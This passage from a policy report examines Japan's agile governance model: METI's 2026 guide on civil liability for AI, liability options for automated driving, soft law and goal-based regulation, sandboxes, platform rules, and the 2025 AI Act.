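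The result was METI's guide *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, published in April 2026. It creates no new rules and does not bind the courts. Negligence remains the general test, and software on its own remains outside product liability, though a machine that contains software can be defective. Japan has therefore not adopted the strict liability proposed in 2021. The European Union has moved closer to that proposal on one point, because its revised product liability directive, in force since December 2024, covers software.

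The guide nevertheless adopts part of the 2021 reasoning. Where AI only assists a person, METI looks at whether that person took proper care. Where AI replaces human judgement and performs at least as well as an ordinary worker, METI looks at whether the company designed and ran the whole process properly. Here it draws on cases about cash machines, in which the Supreme Court examined the bank's care over the whole withdrawal system.

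One of the guide's hypothetical cases shows how its approach differs from strict liability. An inspection company uses AI that detects about 98% of foreign objects, but the system misses a cutter blade in a bag and a consumer is hurt. According to METI's summary of the guide, the company has no duty to recheck every result if it assigned skilled reviewers, watched for deterioration in the model and kept improving it. Under the 2021 proposal, the company would have to compensate the consumer anyway and could include the cost in its fees.

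The guide also gives companies a reason to practise agile governance. If a company analysed its risks in line with the government's AI guidelines, which adopt the model, this can count in its favour when an unusual danger causes harm. Reasonable precautions also make a finding of negligence less likely. Compliance does not decide the case either way. In 2021 the study group had paired relief for companies with insurance or public compensation for victims, but the guide creates no compensation fund, and someone injured by a careful company may have no claim against it.

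METI leaves open how product liability should apply to products that are continuously updated. Courts generally judge whether a product was defective at the time of delivery. If a later update causes a warehouse robot to hit someone, on one view the maker is liable only if the cause was already latent at delivery. On another, courts would consider everything up to the last update, which fits a product that its maker keeps changing.

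Victims will also struggle to prove their cases, because companies hold the evidence and can resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets. METI suggests that courts might presume negligence in exceptional cases, and that a statistical increase in risk can be evidence of causation, though not necessarily proof.

### Automated driving

The 2021 liability ideas received more consideration in transport. In February 2024, Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁, 2024) listed long-term issues for automated vehicles. These included a liability system that would judge only whether a company had searched for risks properly, combined with relief for victims. They also included administrative penalties that would encourage companies to volunteer information. Both closely resemble the study group's proposals. The agency also noted that Japan's existing system of cooperation agreements with prosecutors did not apply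 to the relevant driving and negligence offences.

A working group then compared three options for compensation, set out in デジタル庁's *第5回事務局資料* (2024):

| Option | Who pays | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the burden of proof | The manufacturer, unless it disproves a defect | Gives manufacturers the strongest push towards safety |
| Exempt those who meet set standards | A public fund financed by manufacturers | Lax standards endanger people, and strict ones delay the technology |
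| Keep current law | The vehicle's operator, who can then claim from the manufacturer | Works only if operators can recover the money in practice |

The public fund option is closest to the conditional relief of 2021, but it would apply to any vehicle that met the standards, so nobody would have to separate risk from uncertainty after each crash. But regulators would have to write good standards for a technology that changes quickly, which METI's study group thought they could not do in advance.

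By August 2024, the Digital Agency had a more modest aim. In *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方について* (2024), it proposed that authorities and courts should consider whether a manufacturer had complied with specific, measurable safety standards. It also called for an independent accident investigator with legal powers, since the existing body could only ask companies to cooperate.

Japan's transport ministry plans to submit a bill in January 2027 that would extend recall duties from vehicle manufacturers to the developers of self-driving systems, according to a Nikkei Asia report of 1 December 2026 relayed by the Chinese site ifeng. A manufacturer that buys its driving software from another company may be unable to find a fault quickly, so the duty would fall on the company that knows the software. The government also plans to let the Japan Transport Safety Board investigate accidents involving automated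 vehicles, which would let an outside body check what the companies report.

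## What falls to government, markets, communities and individuals

Companies carry out most of agile governance day to day, but they should not decide alone how much risk other people bear. METI's "Governance Innovation Ver.2" therefore gives government the job of setting minimum goals and bringing the parties together, and relies on customers, communities and individual citizens to judge the results.

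### Goals in law, methods in guidelines

The study group prefers regulation that sets goals to regulation that prescribes methods, because a company that must follow a fixed method can change little when its monitoring shows a problem. The law sets minimum goals for every system it covers, and companies set further goals themselves.

Japan's gas safety law has moved part of the way toward letting plants choose how to meet a safety goal. Plants under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act normally have to shut down once a year for inspection. Since 2017, according to METI's *Agile Governance Update*, plants that use technologies such as real-time sensors and have advanced risk management have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping, although inspections continue.

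The group also wants the law to set goals by function instead of by industry. A combined transport service falls under several industries' laws at once, whereas a single goal for secure payment could apply to both a taxi app and a bank. Regulators would also have to break the work people used to do into separate tasks. A taxi driver, for example, steers but also notices when a passenger falls ill. Older rules could leave such tasks to the driver's good sense, but if software replaces the driver, someone has to decide which of them a machine must perform.

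Ministries are still organised largely by industry, which makes this hard to carry out. According to METI's minutes of the September 2021 meeting, a member who spoke about consumer law said that choosing whether to regulate by company, sector or function would be a major problem. The member added that it is often unclear whether someone on a digital platform is a consumer.

A goal such as "safe" gives a small firm little guidance on its own. "Governance Innovation Ver.2" therefore calls for government and the private sector to write standards and guidelines together, with users, engineers, academics and auditors taking part. Besides documents, these could include ready-made code that a developer builds into a product, or a software connection that automatically collects the data needed to prove compliance. Government would mainly convene the discussions and in some cases certify companies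 that meet the standards.

The group sees two limits to such soft law. Guidelines are quicker to change than statutes but still fall behind technology, and if companies have to follow them in practice, they can hold back innovation just as regulation does. Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI governance really soft* gives an example of the second limit. Compliance with the agriculture ministry's contractual guidelines is a formal condition for some public support, so a company that ignores them is ineligible for that support even though it breaks no law.

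Soft law can also be too weak. METI's Chizuru Suga warned the group about a mass of unenforceable guidelines and suggested connecting agile governance to regulatory reform, auditing and corporate governance. METI's minutes record a similar point in the closing summary of the meeting, that the group would end up with nothing but guidelines if it did only what it could do quickly. Another member, who also wanted to avoid relying on guidelines and soft law alone, suggested that independent committees stand between ministries and industry associations when industries write their own rules.

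### The rule of law

If officials and companies settle most questions through guidelines and negotiation, parliaments and courts have less control over how power is used. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University and a member of the study group, writes in a column in METI's 2021 report that he expects soft law to become more prominent than binding law, and coordinated enforcement more prominent than court judgments. He argues that the rule of law can still serve its purpose, which he sees as restraining the arbitrary use of power, if those who write and enforce soft law are accountable and follow guaranteed procedures. He also wants the people who build influential software to be accountable, since they too hold power over others.

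These are sensible safeguards, but the column does not explain who could challenge a bad guideline, or where. It also leaves companies with legal uncertainty. Suppose a law says that delivery robots must not endanger pedestrians, and a guideline suggests a top speed of 6 km/h. A company keeps to that speed, but its robot injures someone and the regulator decides that the company missed the legal goal. If following the guideline protects the company, the guideline has become a rule that parliament never passed. If it doesn't, the company could not have known what the law required. A workable compromise would let companies rely on a published guideline unless the authority gives reasons for departing from it, and let courts review those reasons.

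In 2022 METI replied to a related worry by saying that constitutional values would continue to change slowly. But in its *Agile Governance Update*, METI also expects values that small groups form by trial and error to spread more often to wider society. This may be a good way to learn, but the participants in a drone trial, for example, are not representative of the people who will later live under the flight paths.

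Yuichi Murakami's *Novelty of Agile Governance in Contemporary Government Discourse* (2024) also questions how new the model is, comparing it with older ideas about adaptive governance and administrative reform. Its cases include France's response to Covid-19, policy evaluation by the Hokkaido government and the regulation of electromagnetic interference from computers. Japanese industry has run a voluntary scheme to control this interference since the 1980s, so shared regulation of a changing technology has a long history. However, interference is a favourable case because a laboratory can measure it. The fairness of a ranking algorithm is harder to measure, so a company's claim to have achieved it is harder to check.

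### Sandboxes and the review of rules

A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial of a new technology or business model, under relaxed rules if necessary. The company learns about the risks, and the regulator learns whether the rules need to change. Britain's financial regulator announced its sandbox in 2016, and Japan started its own in August 2018. The Japanese scheme covers all laws, not only financial ones, and a neutral committee can send recommendations to the responsible ministers through the prime minister.

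By the end of November 2019, the government had certified 13 projects under a wide range of authorities, including the health and environment ministries and the privacy regulator, according to METI's study group. The figure is now old, and it covers trials, not the legal changes that were supposed to follow. Small trials are also a limited guide for this model, because a test with a few hundred volunteers will not show what happens when millions of people use a service, or when it connects to systems that did not exist during the trial. According to METI's minutes, one member suggested starting in a digital copy of the real environment because early experiments in physical space could be dangerous.

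Companies can also ask officials in advance whether a regulation applies to a planned business, or apply for a special exemption if they can keep the activity safe. Exemptions for single companies are quick, but they may give an advantage to firms that know how to apply.

The group also wants government to review all its rules continuously, using data from companies, users and communities. Government would check whether each rule achieves its goal, whether the goal is still right, and whether a guideline or voluntary standard would work better. Finance is furthest ahead. Banks and supervisors already use software to report and analyse some transactions, though the group acknowledged in 2021 that full-scale use was still to come.

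### When markets can govern

Customers constantly evaluate products by buying them, reviewing them or switching to a competitor. The study group therefore considers markets suited to agile governance, but only under four conditions.

| Condition | What the group proposes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fair competition, good information and real options | Disclosure, neutral checks on what companies disclose, competition law, and a right to move one's data to a rival | Large platforms can dictate terms |
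| Flexible and protected rights in data | Contracts, with legal protection against wrongful acquisition and use | The stronger party often writes the contract |
| Infrastructure for trading | Shared systems for identity, payment, contract records and data standards | Competing companies have to connect their systems |
| Dispute resolution | Online courts, mediation and settlement | Traditional procedures cost too much for small claims |

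METI's study group rejects a general property right in data because such a right would let a few holders monopolise information that is more useful when shared. The group would also allow some uses of data without the holder's permission if they cause little or no harm. Contracts are more flexible than property rights, but it is hard to verify that a partner has kept to one, and nobody can take back leaked data.

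The infrastructure condition was far from met in 2021. Japan's amended Banking Act had required banks since 2018 to make efforts to open their systems to other companies' software, but "Governance Innovation Ver.2" reports almost no progress towards making those connections work across banks. In Britain, where the competition authority had set up a body to standardise the connections, 289 companies were providing them by November 2020. The comparison supports a more active role for government than requiring banks to make efforts.

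Online dispute resolution matters most for small losses. Someone who loses 5,000 yen on a faulty purchase will not spend a day in court to recover it. "Governance Innovation Ver.2" also considers contracts that software enforces automatically, but notes that mistakes are hard to correct afterwards.

The group itself doubts that the first condition holds where large platforms dominate. People formally consent to a platform's terms, but the group questions whether that choice is free when they have no real alternative. Traditional consumer and labour law protected particular kinds of people with little bargaining power, whereas platforms can now dictate terms to businesses and individuals of every kind. Disclosure alone will not solve this, because a customer who understands the terms may still have no other option. The group adds that platforms have little reason to change unless they face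 legal sanctions or fatal damage to their reputation.

Even a competitive market would leave out people who are not customers. A pedestrian cannot choose which brand of automated car drives past, so liability law and public participation must supplement the market.

### The platform transparency law

Japan's 2020 law on digital platforms shows how the state might put some of the missing pressure on companies. It requires large platforms, such as online shopping malls, to disclose their trading terms, set up their own procedures for fair dealing and send the government a yearly report that includes a self-assessment. The Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry then reviews how each platform operates, hears from business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The platform must make voluntary efforts to improve in response.

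METI's *Agile Governance Update* presents these reviews as agile governance by both companies and government, since they may also lead the government to revise its own ordinances and guidelines. The process gives outsiders a regular chance to contradict what a company says about itself. But improvement remains largely voluntary, and a seller who depends on a platform may hesitate to criticise it.

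In June 2024 Japan's parliament added stricter rules for part of this market by passing a separate law on competition in smartphone software, which came fully into force in December 2025. The law prohibits designated companies from certain conduct, such as blocking rival app stores, with exceptions for purposes such as security. The Fair Trade Commission can impose a surcharge of 20% of the relevant sales for serious violations. Japan's choice of specific prohibitions in a fast-changing digital market is not what one would expect from the case against fixed rules. It fits better with the group's doubts about platforms and its view that the division between law and voluntary action should itself be open to revision.

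### Communities and individuals

Public opposition can stop a project that breaks no law. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced a plan for a data-driven district in Toronto. Residents and campaign groups objected to the collection of data about citizens, and the company abandoned the plan in May 2020. METI's study group attributes the withdrawal to the lack of a governance model that people could trust, although the company blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

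Social norms can respond to a new situation faster than legislation, but they can also form around false information. "Governance Innovation Ver.2" warns of social division and of online attacks that threaten people's private lives. It calls on platforms to disclose how they select what users see, neutral institutions to assess accuracy, and public bodies to publish reliable data. It also expresses hope for a culture that tolerates mistakes and looks for their causes rather than for someone to blame. Such a culture would help engineers report faults, but a company could also use it to dismiss fair criticism. People will tolerate failure more readily if they know victims will receive compensation.

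For political participation, the group points to Decidim, an online platform that Barcelona developed through a European project. Anyone with an account can make proposals and join discussions, but only registered citizens of the city can take part in decisions. Its uses include participatory budgeting, in which citizens propose and vote on local investments. In Japan, the non-profit Code for Japan built a Covid-19 information site for local governments and belongs to a network of more than 80 local groups. It also worked with Kakogawa, which in 2020 became the first Japanese city to introduce Decidim, according to METI's *Agile Governance Update*.

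These examples show that the tools exist, but not how often public proposals changed a decision. METI acknowledged in 2022 that existing channels, such as public comments, had too little effect on administration. It argued that people would take part only if their suggestions led to suitable changes.

The study group also wants people to help design the systems they use. Open-source software lets anyone inspect and change the code, but it is often unclear who is responsible for faults. Most people cannot read code, and their reviews usually cover only what appears on the screen. The group suggests simulations that would let them see a system from its operator's side. Residents might adjust how cautiously an automated bus approaches crossings and see the effect on journey times and near misses, though the operator would still choose which settings to show them.

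The 2021 report covers communities less than companies. According to METI's minutes, one member of the group said that communities had been prominent in its first phase but had become hard to see in the second, and that trials should include communities that monitor companies. Another member observed that the report gave little space to fundamental institutions such as participatory democracy. This is a serious gap, because a model that relaxes government control of companies needs strong outside checks on them.

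### Governance of governance

For governance of governance, the study group offers a sample division of the work between law, companies, markets and communities:

1. The law fixes the level of the goals.
2. Companies choose the means.
3. Customers, communities and individuals judge what companies do.
4. Government or a neutral body brings the parties together to build shared infrastructure where cooperation works better than competition.

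The division of responsibility depends on the risk. The law might prescribe even the details for nuclear power plants, where an accident could be catastrophic, while low-risk technologies may need no regulation. Where ordinary customers cannot tell whether a product meets its goal, a specialised neutral body could certify it. The parties would review the whole arrangement repeatedly, like every other part of the cycle.

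These exceptions make the proposal more reasonable than a general preference for soft law. But they rely on someone sorting technologies by risk before much is known about them. An AI system that recommends films is easy to classify, while one that controls part of an electricity grid may need to be treated more like a nuclear plant. The group gives no threshold for moving from one approach to another.

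It also matters who decides which risks the law should cover. The 2021 report recommends open public agencies in which experts and stakeholders take part. METI's *Agile Governance Update* says the discussions should be neutral but expects companies to help lead them, because they know most about the technology. A company would then help make this decision about its own risks. Agencies should hear companies' evidence because of what they know, but that knowledge doesn't justify giving them a leading part in the decision.

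Because digital services cross borders, some of this work has to be international. The group favours shared technical standards, cooperation between investigators and links between national sandboxes. In November 2020 Japan and six other countries set up Agile Nations, a network for cooperation on rules for innovation.

### The 2025 AI law and the AI Basic Plan

Japan's AI Act gives the government a coordinating role much like the one the study group described. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026), the government can plan nationally, support research, request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance. The basic plan promises constant review, which resembles the outer loop at national level.

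The AI Act departs from the sample division at the first step because it does not set a level of safety that companies must reach. The government's guidelines under the Act encourage measures suited to each party's circumstances, but they neither define "appropriateness" nor set mandatory standards, as Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) notes. Binding minimums have to come from other laws. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) describes Japan's strategy as a combination of existing law and soft-law guidelines. This combination leaves gaps wherever older laws do not anticipate what AI can do. The government also has less to review than under the platform law, because the AI Act does not require companies to file yearly self-assessments.

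It is uncertain how much of this comes from the 2021 report. The clearest sign of its influence outside METI is the set of digital principles the government adopted in December 2021. One of them, named "Agile Governance", calls for regulation that focuses on results, uses data and stays open to revision. Its name, content and date, five months after the report, suggest that it drew on the study group's work, although similar ideas were also circulating abroad.

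The platform law resembles agile governance, but Parliament passed it in May 2020, before the study group had published its first report. METI described the law as agile governance only afterwards. METI was responsible for both the law and the study group's work, so the two may share a common origin.

The AI Act falls somewhere between these cases. Oberlaender, in *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, studies four METI reports from 2019 to 2025 and the policy debate around the law, and finds that Japan adapted global ideas to stress flexibility, collaboration and competitiveness. This connects the law to the same policy thinking, but it does not show that its drafters took particular provisions from the 2021 report. The label "agile" is weak evidence by itself, since CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* applies it to Japan's soft-law approach in general, while Totaro, in *Agile Governance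 and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a move from soft law to a more structured hybrid.

METI evidently considers the model incomplete. In September 2025, the month the AI Act came fully into force, the ministry published *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), which argues for reforming regulation, sanctions and liability together to put agile governance into practice.
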